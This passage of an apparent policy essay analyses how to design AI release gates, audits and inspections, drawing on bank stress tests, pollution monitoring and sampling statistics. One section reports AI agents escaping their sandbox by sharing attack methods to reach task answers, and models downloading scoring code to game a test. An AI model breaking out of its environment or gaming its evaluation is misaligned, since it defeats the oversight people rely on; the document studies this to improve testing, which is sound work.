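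Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark in this way. Partial disclosure can do better still. The regulator might reveal only whether its estimate is above or below a certain level, to make banks with a low estimate more cautious. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

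Full disclosure works better than secrecy when very different banks face the same pass mark. Suppose another bank loses only 0.7 by failing. With a secret test and a pass mark of 0.375, this bank buys any asset worth more than about 0.38, including many that are bad for society. A mark of 0.5 would lead it to buy exactly the assets that are good for society, but would deter the first bank from good investments. AI developers differ at least as much. Failing a test might be an inconvenience for a company with many products and a disaster for one that depends on a single release, so the result in favour of secrecy may not apply to a gate with one threshold for all developers.

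Until 2018, the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of its stress-test models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks tailor their portfolios to the models and take risks that the test measured badly. Since 2019, the Fed has given more detail on some equations and shown how its models treat hypothetical loans. Leitner and Williams point out that publishing such examples could lead banks to hold similar assets. Published examples of AI safety tests could likewise leave every developer with the same safety gaps.

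Kupiec, who has long argued for more openness, writes in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality prevents independent checks of the models' accuracy, and that data from the 2008 financial crisis show inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at great cost. Similarly, a badly designed pre-release test could block a safe model or make developers spend money on safeguards that protect nobody.

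The Federal Reserve now leans towards disclosure. In October 2025, it asked for public comment on its models, on how it designs the hypothetical recessions, and on the recession for the 2026 test (Federal Reserve 2025). Under the proposal, it would publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and would have to consult the public before making any important change to them (findknowdo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

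In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted a recession scenario much like the one it had proposed. It left the related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones using models that reflect public comments. Comments on the proposed disclosure process were due by 21 February, according to a Federal Reserve memo. Some lawmakers have challenged the disclosure plan, and the title of Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* compares it to giving out the answers.

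The proposal is evidence that secrecy is hard to defend once a test determines how much money a company must set aside, but it doesn't yet show how banks behave when they know the models. An AI regulator that could block a release worth billions should expect similar complaints and lawsuits.

### Publishing the standard and hiding the questions

A release gate can be more open than a secret stress test. The evaluator can publish the threshold, the grading rules and the full range of hazard areas, while keeping secret the individual questions and, if it cannot test every area, which areas it will test. Developers would then know the standard they had to meet, and could challenge a grading rule that marked safe behaviour as a failure.

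Practice questions in every area would also help, because they make problems cheaper to find. In the example with ten hazard areas, a developer that pays 5 million per fix fixes nothing when the draw is secret. If good practice material lowers the cost to 3 million, it fixes all ten under the same draw. Small developers without safety teams would probably gain most. The practice questions need to cover the same hazards as the hidden ones without resembling them so closely that memorising the answers would help a developer pass.

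The evaluator could let outsiders scrutinise the hidden questions by releasing them after retiring them, or by showing them in confidence to an independent reviewer. Early release helps developers understand a failure but uses up the pool of questions faster. A reviewer can find mistakes without revealing anything to developers, but the public then has to trust the reviewer. Scrutiny is especially important because a private test can end up measuring something different from the public test it replaces, as Dave and colleagues' simulation showed.

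### Behaviours missing from the pool

An evaluator can only draw tests that are in its pool, however carefully it guards them. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models to recreate the behaviour behind the incident and find out whether existing tests could have predicted it.

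They divide the incident into four steps. An agent with an impossible task tried to get internet access through a shared server and left test files there. Another agent noticed files from its peers and posted a request for help. Agents that saw such requests replied with working attack methods. One agent then used a posted method to leave OpenAI's systems and reach the answers to its task on Hugging Face's servers.

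Slocum and colleagues found that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviours, and that safety researchers had not flagged them as especially concerning. Drawing more questions from a pool of such tests, or hiding the questions better, would not have helped. Existing tests also tend to check for one kind of misbehaviour in one run, whereas the incident combined several kinds over many thousands of runs, and some of the steps looked fairly harmless on their own.

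For each step, Slocum and colleagues built a simplified copy of the environment and ran each model 64 times. At the first step, GLM 5.2, a publicly available model, tried to trick the server into making internet requests in all 64 runs and left test files in seven. It expressed doubts about hacking in only two runs, and went ahead both times, but it objected to making up the missing data in 47. An evaluator whose test pool was mostly honesty tests might have concluded that this model was well behaved.

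Requests for help were rare in the copy but became much more common after the researchers added a sentence telling the model it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. A test can therefore include the right task and still miss the behaviour if the conditions differ from those in actual use. The copies were simpler than OpenAI's real systems, and a program imitated the other agents, so the measured rates are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurred in the incident.

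Automated search can enlarge the pool. Slocum and colleagues gave an AI auditor a general description of each behaviour and had it invent scenarios to provoke it. The auditor succeeded at all four steps, though requests for help again took by far the most computing power. When another model reviewed each batch of attempts and suggested ideas for the next, the computing needed for an 80 per cent chance of success at that step fell by a factor of 2.2. A person still had to describe what to look for, and here the description came from the incident. A gate that relies on such searches also needs a way to turn new incidents into tests quickly, as in Truong and colleagues' model.

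Models can also uncover hidden test content. In some runs of the second step, they found a flaw in the service hosting the experiment and downloaded its source code, including the scoring rules. They concluded that asking other agents for help would raise their scores and started doing so, although this was the misbehaviour the test was meant to detect. Slocum and colleagues excluded the runs in which models had read the code. An evaluator that hides its questions and scoring rules from the developer therefore also has to prevent the model from accessing them.

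## Which models to inspect, and when

Secret questions motivate a developer only if it expects to be tested. An evaluator that cannot test every model can choose at random which releases to test and when, so that every developer has some reason to prepare. That reason may be weak unless failing also brings a heavy penalty, as the earlier example of testing one release in five showed.

### How likely an inspection has to be

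Let *C* be what a developer saves by falling short of the standard, *V* the value of release, *q* the chance of inspection and *F* the fine for a violation. A developer that complies ends up with *V* − *C*. A developer that falls short keeps *V* if nobody inspects its model, but loses the release and pays the fine if somebody does. On average it ends up with *V* − *q*(*V* + *F*), so complying is at least as profitable when

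*q*(*V* + *F*) ≥ *C*.

With *V* at 100 million dollars and *C* at 30 million, the chance of inspection must be at least 0.3 if there is no fine. A fine of 200 million lowers this minimum to 0.1. Heavier fines therefore reduce the need for inspections, but a developer cannot pay more than it owns, and a law may cap the fine. If the most a developer can pay is 50 million, the chance must be at least 0.2.

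The required chance also depends on several things that the designer may not know or control.

| Case | No fine | Fine of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Falling short saves 30 million | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Falling short saves 60 million | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Inspections catch only 60% of violations | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Failing only delays release, at a cost of 20 million | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Complying costs more than release is worth | 1.00 | 0.33 |

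A developer that can fix its model after failing loses only the costs of the fix and the delay, plus any fine, instead of the whole value of release. In the bottom row, the developer would never comply, so the designer has to make it give up on release. Without a fine, the designer can do this only by making inspection certain.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that complies can still fail. If inspections catch 60 per cent of violations but fail 10 per cent of compliant models, the chance of inspection needed to deter violations without a fine rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

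A pre-release test can stop a dangerous model from being released. A fine after release, even one that deters most developers, does not undo the harm caused by the others, for example if someone has already used a model to make a weapon. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) distinguishes audits before a decision, when the planner can still withhold everything, from audits afterwards, when the winner already has the benefit and punishment is limited.

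### Twelve releases a year

If there are twelve releases a year and each test costs 5 million dollars, testing them all costs 60 million. Testing each release with a probability of 30 per cent costs 18 million on average, a saving of 42 million. If that probability is enough to deter every developer from violating the rules, the designer loses nothing by testing fewer releases. But if some developers violate the rules anyway, on average 70 per cent of their violations will go untested.

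If one of the twelve is such a violator, the designer saves 42 million dollars but allows 0.7 unsafe releases a year. This is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does less than 60 million dollars of damage. More generally, testing every release is better when the share of undeterred violators multiplied by the damage each would do is greater than the cost of a test. For damage of 1 billion dollars, the level in Anthropic's draft bill, testing everything is better if more than one release in 200 comes from an undeterred violator, and no regulator could be confident that the share is lower than that.

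Because there are so few releases, an evaluator that decides separately and at random whether to test each one will run no tests in about one year in 70. It could instead commit to exactly four tests a year, but if it used them all by August, developers could release any model untested for the rest of the year.

The evaluator should test every frontier model release. The tests cost little compared with what the releases are worth, and if every release is tested, the designer does not have to guess how much each developer would save by cheating. The case for checking only some is stronger where there are many more things to check, such as updates, smaller models and developers' own safety reports.

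### Whom to audit

An inspector usually knows some facts about a model, such as how much computing power its training used, but must rely on the developer's report for others, such as how well its safeguards performed. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study the same mix of known and self-reported facts in social services. An agency scores applicants on both and helps everyone above a threshold. It can audit only some applicants, and those caught lying lose the help and pay a fine.

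The agency should not audit applicants whose known facts already guarantee that they qualify, and it should always audit a claim that cannot be true. Estornell and colleagues prove that it should use the same audit probability for all other successful applicants who could have gained by lying. If it audited some of these claims less often, liars would make those claims, so it would do better to shift audits towards them until the probabilities were equal.

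For example, an evaluator might have the budget to audit four of twelve safety reports, when four of the twelve models are too weak to breach the standard. Spreading the audits over all twelve gives each report a one-in-three chance of being audited. Leaving out the four weak models raises the chance for the rest to one in two. If release is worth 100 million and the fine is 100 million, a one-in-two chance is exactly enough to deter a developer that could not pass honestly.

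Working out who could gain by lying may take an impractical amount of computing when there are many applicants and complicated scores. The calculation is easy for a dozen AI models, but an evaluator may not know which models are too weak to be dangerous.

Uniform audits suit a threshold because every successful lie earns the same reward. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) let the reward depend on the claim. They also assume that if several patterns of lying would suit the applicants equally well, the applicants will choose the one that harms the auditor most. In this model, audit rates should rise with the reward for lying, relative to the penalty, so that no false claim is much more tempting than the rest.

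Suppose a gate grants three kinds of permission. A limited trial is worth 20 million dollars to the developer, sale to businesses 60 million and public release 100 million. A developer caught making a false claim loses the permission and pays a further 100 million. Every developer qualifies for at least a trial, so audits only have to reduce the expected value of lying to no more than the 20 million an honest developer is sure of, rather than to zero. Auditing 25 per cent of the claims for business sale and 40 per cent of those for public release reduces the expected value of either lie to 20 million. The evaluator doesn't have to audit claims for trials.

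At exactly those rates, lying and honesty are equally profitable, and in the worst case developers lie. The auditor therefore has to audit slightly more often. Because a smaller increase would always work too, an optimal policy may not exist. Das and colleagues give a fast method for getting as close to optimal as the auditor wants. They also prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor. They mention Chinese export fines of up to ten times the illicit turnover. If the penalty in the example were ten times the value of the permission, the audit rates would fall to about 7 and 8 per cent.

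Under their assumptions, the auditor gains nothing from looking at the overall pattern of claims before setting the rates. One assumption is that no single applicant is large enough to affect that pattern, which is false in a market with five to ten developers.

Adapting audits to individual records is more useful when the same participants return repeatedly. Dai and colleagues study a planner that repeatedly gives a resource to one of several claimants and cannot charge, fine or take anything back. If the planner audits winners with a fixed probability, it must accept either many audits or large losses from false claims. If it instead adapts the audits to each claimant's history and uses them to punish false claims in later rounds, its total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An AI regulator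 could similarly inspect a developer more often after finding an error in one of its safety reports. But the regulator would have few rounds to learn from, and a developer about to make one very valuable release may not care about later ones.

### Fixed dates or surprise

Released models change, so an evaluator also has to decide when to inspect them again. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose product quality is either high or low and changes at random. Quality is more likely to be high if the firm makes an effort. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's belief about current quality, and an inspection reveals the true quality. The regulator wants the firm to keep making an effort, and may also want to know the quality for other reasons, such as preventing an accident.

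With fixed dates, the firm has a strong incentive just before an inspection and a weak one just after. Surprise inspections that are equally likely at any time keep the incentive constant, so fewer are needed. Suppose that today's work matters to the firm only through the next inspection, and that its value falls exponentially with the wait, to 37 per cent after a year. Suppose also that the firm will do the work only if it expects at least two thirds of the value to remain. To keep the firm working right after each inspection, fixed inspections must be no more than 4.9 months apart, or about two and a half a year. Random inspections need to average only two a year.

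But random inspections at that rate would leave about one year in seven without any. Varas and colleagues therefore find that random inspections are best when the main aim is to give firms an incentive to maintain quality, and fixed reviews are best when it is to learn what their quality is. When both matter, the best policy is to leave each firm uninspected for a period after an inspection, because its quality is unlikely to have changed much yet. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the others at random, with a constant chance of inspection. The paper's examples are restaurant hygiene, which inspectors typically check by surprise, and aircraft, which have scheduled checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

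A fixed-length holiday from inspection would be risky for AI models. The paper assumes that quality drifts at random and the firm can only influence the odds, but a developer can weaken a model's safeguards overnight. Any update that affects safeguards should therefore end the holiday.

The best timing of inspections also depends on the kind of work being inspected. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) considers a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Random inspections are best if effort mainly delays breakdowns, and periodic inspections are best if it mainly brings breakthroughs closer. Most work on a released model's safeguards is meant to prevent breakdowns, which favours random inspections.

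Inspections on fixed dates can also work when firms report their own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) describes a regulator that encourages a firm both to comply and to disclose any lapses. The regulator can get the greatest possible compliance by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the firm is reporting a problem. A developer that reliably reports incidents may therefore need fewer surprise inspections, but the regulator first has to make reporting worthwhile.

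### Pollution on unwatched days

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when inspection dates are known in advance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles in the air on only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

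The satellite measured 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days. Little besides monitoring follows a six-day cycle, so other explanations are unlikely. The gap disappeared after a monitor was shut down, and it did not appear around sites that measured every day. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Polluters seem to have cut back briefly on monitored days rather than moved their pollution to other days.

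Local governments may have helped, since they face penalties if their county breaks the limit. Zou studied 346 cities and metropolitan areas and found that public appeals to reduce pollution were 10 per cent more likely on monitoring days. Monitoring one day in six saved about $12 million a year compared with daily monitoring, because a site cost roughly $21,000 a year to run on that schedule and $41,000 to run every day.

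The EPA Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found worse air when monitors were off. Fine-particle pollution was on average 9 per cent higher on the off-days of sites that measured one day in three, and about 4 per cent higher when sites meant to run daily were offline. The daily sites had no scheduled off-days for polluters to plan around, so the published dates may not explain all of the 9 per cent.

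Local agencies might also switch monitors off when they expect bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method for detecting this. The inspectors stressed that their own results did not show deliberate cheating at any particular site. But among the sites where air was worse when monitors were offline, 18 per cent would have gone from meeting the standard to breaking it once the inspectors counted the gap. The EPA accepted the inspectors' advice to stop distributing the schedule widely and to compare the monitors regularly with other measurements.

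An AI developer could respond to a known test date in much the same way, by tightening its filters or adding human reviewers for a week. The size of the effect in factories can't be applied to developers, because a factory has to lose production to cut its pollution, while a developer may be able to change a filter setting at almost no cost. Gaming was concentrated among factories near the legal limit, and the pattern is probably similar for developers, since one that would pass comfortably has little reason to game the test.

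Zou could detect the gap only because satellite data covered the days when the monitors were not measuring. An evaluator needs a similar independent source of data, such as test requests sent from ordinary customer accounts at times the developer does not know.

### Random visits against inspectors' judgement

Surprise inspections are not enough if inspectors visit the wrong places. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate for randomly chosen industrial plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title from J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments.

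The extra visits led to only slightly better compliance. In the working paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimated that inspections chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations, not a direct comparison of the two policies.

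Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting for the weak effect of the extra visits. The deterrence condition helps explain why targeting matters so much here. The 2014 version of their study found that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extremely polluting plants. Ordinary violators therefore faced a small expected penalty, which would still be small if it doubled.

This result is compatible with the case for uniform audits because the two inspectors have different information and different aims. Estornell and colleagues' agency wants to make lying unprofitable and cannot tell which suspicious claims are false. The Gujarat regulator wants to reduce pollution, which varies enormously between plants, and it has some idea which plants pollute most. Its information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues find that better monitoring would have lowered emissions further.

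AI evaluators are probably somewhere between the two. They can learn something about each developer from past incidents and earlier test results, but a new model may have dangers that its predecessors lacked. Evaluators could focus most of their inspections where they expect problems and choose the rest at random. The random inspections would deter developers that evaluators trust too much and show how often evaluators miss violations.

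### Paying inspectors to find problems

Private inspectors add another incentive problem. Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Inspecting more often does not deter violations if inspectors will not report them.

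Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, look for a better way to pay private inspectors of AI. In a "regulatory market", the government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire one of several licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets. A regulator can invest in detection tools, which in the main example cost 1 unit and detect 60 per cent of unsafe companies. Without the investment it detects none. Companies can see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how safe to be.

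The government might pay a regulator a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. But when the regulator invests in detection, companies that respond to good detection behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it invested. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A bigger bounty does not solve this, because the regulator collects no bounty when the companies are safe.

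Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator the 1.2 from the start and taking it back from any that lets an unsafe company through. A regulator with good tools keeps 0.2 after costs, and one without them ends up with nothing. In simulations, many regulators then invested in good tools when companies would otherwise take risks that society would rather avoid. Better detection did not always help, because it could also slow companies down when the risk was low. In their model, a detection rate of about 60 per cent worked best, but that number depends on how they represent the race between companies.

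The government can take the money back only if it finds out what the regulators missed. It could retest a random sample of the models they approved. Since approved models are already in use, the retests would protect the public mainly by making the regulators more careful.

### Beta testing before full release

Testing a model on a limited number of users gives the regulator a second chance to stop it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose a two-stage rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first either lets a developer release its model to everyone or requires a beta test and caps the number of users. After seeing the test results, it either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. They count red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, as a form of beta testing.

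Guerreiro and colleagues begin their argument for this rule by showing how charging developers for the harm they cause can fail. Suppose the regulator sees a 10 per cent chance of 100 million dollars of damage, and a more optimistic developer sees a 2 per cent chance. The developer expects to pay 2 million, so it releases the model for a profit of 5 million, although the regulator expects 10 million of damage. The regulator could charge for expected damage in advance, but it would need to know how optimistic the developer is to set the right charge, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users works without this knowledge, and they prove that the two-stage rule achieves the best outcome in their model.

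The best size of the test depends on how quickly it produces information. Let *κ* be the number of users that makes useful information certain. A smaller test with *μ* users produces it with probability (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. If the population is *N*, the best size is

*μ* = *κ* · (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. *Λ* compares the expected gain per person from a better-informed decision on full release with the expected net harm from each test user. With a population of 100 million, *κ* at 1 million, *α* at 0.5 and *Λ* at 0.01, the regulator should allow 250,000 users, which gives a 50 per cent chance of learning what it needs to know. If *Λ* doubles, the best test has a million users. If the regulator already expects the benefits of immediate release to outweigh the harm, it should skip the test.

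Financial regulators use a similar approach. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try new products on limited groups of customers. More than 50 other regulators have since done the same. Pilot schemes for self-driving cars work similarly.

Beta testing suits harms, such as bad medical advice, that grow with the number of users and stop when the developer withdraws the model. It is much less suited to catastrophic misuse, because a single user among 250,000 may be enough to cause the harm, and a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing the files needed to run it. Tests of dangerous capabilities therefore have to come before any outside user has access. As with the pollution monitors, a developer may take more care during the beta test than afterwards, so the regulator should require the same safeguards at full release.

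### Random checks after release

Developers may update their models far too often after release for every update to be tested. If they make 600 updates a year in total, full tests at 5 million dollars each would cost 3 billion. Skipping the safety work on one update might save a developer 1 million, while having to withdraw the product would cost it 100 million, so a 1 per cent chance of inspection is just enough to deter skipping. Testing one update in 50 would double that chance and cost about 60 million a year, the same as testing all twelve full releases.

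Random checks work only if inspectors can reliably detect a bad update and the threat of withdrawal is credible. Even then, a bad update may be in use for some time before anyone finds it. That delay is tolerable if the update slightly weakens a filter, but not if it gives the model a dangerous new capability or removes a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. Every update of that kind should go through the same tests at the gate as a new release. Because developers describe their own updates, the random checks should cover some updates that developers have called minor.

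## Sample sizes, repeated attempts and error rates

Even an evaluator that inspects every release sees only a sample of what each model does. Suppose the standard allows at most 1 per cent of a model's responses to dangerous requests to be harmful. The evaluator sends 300 such requests and passes the model only if none of the responses is harmful.

### No failures in 300 trials

If a model's true rate of harmful responses is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability that all 300 trials produce no harmful response is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A model at the 1 per cent limit passes 4.9 per cent of the time, and one at 2 per cent passes 0.2 per cent of the time.

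A system that fails at the limit of 1 per cent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing *n* trials without a failure. To keep that chance to at most 5 per cent, the evaluator needs at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 trials, which rounds up to 299, or about 300. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 trials without a failure and a limit of 0.01 per cent needs about 30,000.

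The rule often fails safe models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, passes only 22 per cent of the time. A developer that wants a 95 per cent chance of passing has to bring the rate down to about 0.017 per cent, roughly a sixtieth of the limit. To reduce these false fails without allowing more false passes, the evaluator has to run more trials and tolerate a few failures.

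| Rule | Model at 0.5% passes | Model at 1% passes | Model at 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trials, no failures | 22% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| The same test, up to ten attempts | 92% | 39.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 trials, up to 4 failures | 44% | 2.9% | under 0.1% |
| 3,000 trials, up to 20 failures | 92% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| 525 trials, no failures, up to ten attempts | 53% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |

These figures all assume independent trials. If the 300 requests are 30 scenarios in ten phrasings each, and a model always treats the ten phrasings alike, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 trials. A model whose failure rate is at the limit would then pass 74 per cent of the time.

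### Repeated attempts

A developer whose model fails may submit it again without having made it any safer. If a model at the limit has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰, or 39.5 per cent.

Ten attempts use up to 3,000 trials. A single test of 3,000 trials that allows 20 failures passes the model with a 0.5 per cent failure rate just as often as the ten attempts do, but it passes the model with a failure rate at the limit only 3.5 per cent of the time. It does better because it counts every failure, whereas repeated testing discards the failures from earlier attempts.

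Limiting the number of attempts helps, but even two attempts at the original test give a model at the limit a 9.6 per cent chance of passing. To restore the 5 per cent error rate over ten attempts, each attempt needs an error rate of about 0.5 per cent, which takes 525 clean trials. Safe models are more likely to fail this stricter test, as the last row of the table shows.

The designer can also leave the number of attempts open and raise the standard each time. For example, it could allow an error rate of 2.5 per cent on the first attempt and halve the rate on each later one, so that the rates never add up to more than 5 per cent. The first attempt then needs 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505, an increase of about 69 per retry. A developer that has repaired its model can still pass, but one relying on luck is less likely to pass each time.

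This calculation holds even if the developer changes the model between attempts, as long as the evaluator draws fresh questions each time. If the evaluator reuses old questions, the developer can fix the specific failures it has seen. The designer should also count any appeal that reruns the test as an attempt.

### Choosing among private versions

Developers can also make many attempts at once by testing several versions of a model and submitting the one with the best score. If ten versions are equally safe and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will on average be 7.7 points above the true level.

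*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models using visitors' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The site let developers test unreleased versions privately and publish only the result for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site's main leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

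The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to measure the effect of chance alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from testing many versions, but it reports the results inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

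LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect fades as new votes come in. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that every developer could test privately, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

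LMArena is right that the experiment with identical copies shows only ordinary noise, but ordinary noise is enough for a developer to gain by testing several versions and keeping the best score. If each score had a standard error of about 5 points, the best of 50 equally good versions would be expected to gain about 11 points, and scores based on fewer votes would allow a larger gain. The objection to the simulation is also fair, since the size of the gain depends on how much the scores vary.

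When versions really differ, the one voters like best may not be the one the public gets. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it had tested was customised to appeal to human voters. They added the publicly downloadable version to the site and promised to update their policies.

In September 2025, LMArena (2025) published a policy of marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The version in force in April 2026, from the renamed Arena (2026), keeps this rule. It also allows a model to be listed shortly before its public release if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but developers may still test several unreleased versions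 privately and withdraw any of them.

Fresh votes correct the score because they play no part in choosing the version. A release gate can use the same principle, but its fresh data must be available before release. The developer should be able to compare any number of versions on its own tests, then submit one frozen version for a test on questions that played no part in the choice. A model at the 1 per cent limit then has the usual 4.9 per cent chance of passing, however many versions the developer discarded. If the evaluator instead tests ten such versions and lets the developer release any that pass, the chance of a false pass is back at 39.5 per cent.

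### How noise changes investment

A noisy test also changes how much developers invest. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study a certificate for AI agents that act inside a user's accounts on digital platforms. A platform may not exclude a certified agent merely because it is automated. Let *i* be the agent developer's investment and *K*(*i*) the agent's true risk, which falls as investment rises. The certifier observes the risk plus a random error and issues the certificate if the total is no higher than a limit *L*. The effect of a little more investment on the chance of certification is

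*f*(*L* − *K*(*i*)) · [−*K*′(*i*)].

Here *f* is the density of the error, meaning how likely errors close to a given size are, and −*K*′(*i*) is the reduction in risk from a little more investment. Investment therefore raises the chance of certification most when an error of ordinary size could change the result and when a little more investment greatly reduces risk. With the numbers Zhang and Xu use in their simulations, a unit of investment reduces risk only a quarter as much once the developer has invested half a unit.

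At a release gate, a developer's gain from one more point of safety is the value of release times the probability density of its test score at the threshold. In the earlier example, release is worth 50 million dollars and raising safety by *d* points costs *d*²/2 million. If the test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, another point of safety is worth about 4 million dollars to a developer at the threshold, 2.4 million to one 5 points above or below it, and half a million to one 10 points away. The table shows how many points of improvement each developer pays for.

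| Starting level | Exact test | Error of 1 point | Error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 below the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 8 below | 8 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 below | 4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| At the threshold | 0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 above | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

With an error of 5 points, developers near the threshold invest most. Even one that starts above it invests something to guard against an unlucky score, much as it would if approval were deliberately randomised. The developer that starts 8 points below nearly gives up, because it would have to spend heavily for an uncertain result. With a more precise test, that developer improves by slightly more than it needs to pass, to leave a margin for error.

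A more precise test needs many more questions. If safety is the percentage of questions a model handles correctly and the threshold is 65, a standard error of 5 points requires about 91 questions, while a standard error of 1 point requires about 2,275. As the earlier example showed, greater precision can also lead developers to fake more, so the right sample size depends on how the designer expects them to respond.

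Under a rule of no failures in 300 trials, cutting the harmful rate from 1 to 0.9 per cent raises the chance of passing by less than 2 percentage points, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent raises it by 19. The rule therefore gives the strongest incentive to improve to developers whose models are already well inside the limit, and almost none to a developer whose model has a harmful rate of 2 per cent.

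Zhang and Xu conclude that a noisy certificate needs monitoring, liability and suspension to deal with false passes, and appeals and retests to deal with false fails. They don't work out how appeals would affect the number of false passes. A certifier can prevent some false passes by demanding high confidence, which amounts to a stricter standard. With an error of 5 points, a certifier that requires a model to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring above 65 in effect requires a true level of about 73.

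### Who applies, and with how much data

So far we have assumed that the evaluator chooses the sample size and every developer takes the test. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let the applicant decide whether to apply and how much data to collect. Their main example is a drug company that knows how effective its drug is, pays a fixed cost plus a cost for each patient in the trial, and earns revenue *R* if the regulator approves the drug.

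The regulator announces only an error level α, the highest acceptable chance of approving a drug that is no better than existing treatments. This level is usually 5 per cent. A higher α makes the test easier to pass, so companies with less effective drugs find it worthwhile to apply.

A drug exactly as good as existing treatments passes with probability α, whatever the size of the trial. Its maker would therefore run the smallest trial allowed and apply only if α*R* covers the cost. Hossain and colleagues call the level at which this company breaks even the critical error level. In their model it works out as

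critical α = (fixed cost + cost of the smallest allowed trial) / *R*.

Below the critical error level, no company with an ineffective drug applies, so there are no false passes. Lowering α further gains the regulator nothing and drives away companies with effective drugs. The best error level is therefore never lower than the critical level. Above it, the regulator has to trade off false passes against false fails. If false passes are much more harmful than false fails, the best level may be close to the critical level.

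Hossain and colleagues use rough public figures for cancer, heart and vaccine development, and find that the customary 5 per cent standard is close to the critical level for drugs with typical revenues. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, however, it is between 10 and 20 per cent. The customary standard may therefore keep useful drugs with modest revenues off the market without stopping any bad ones.

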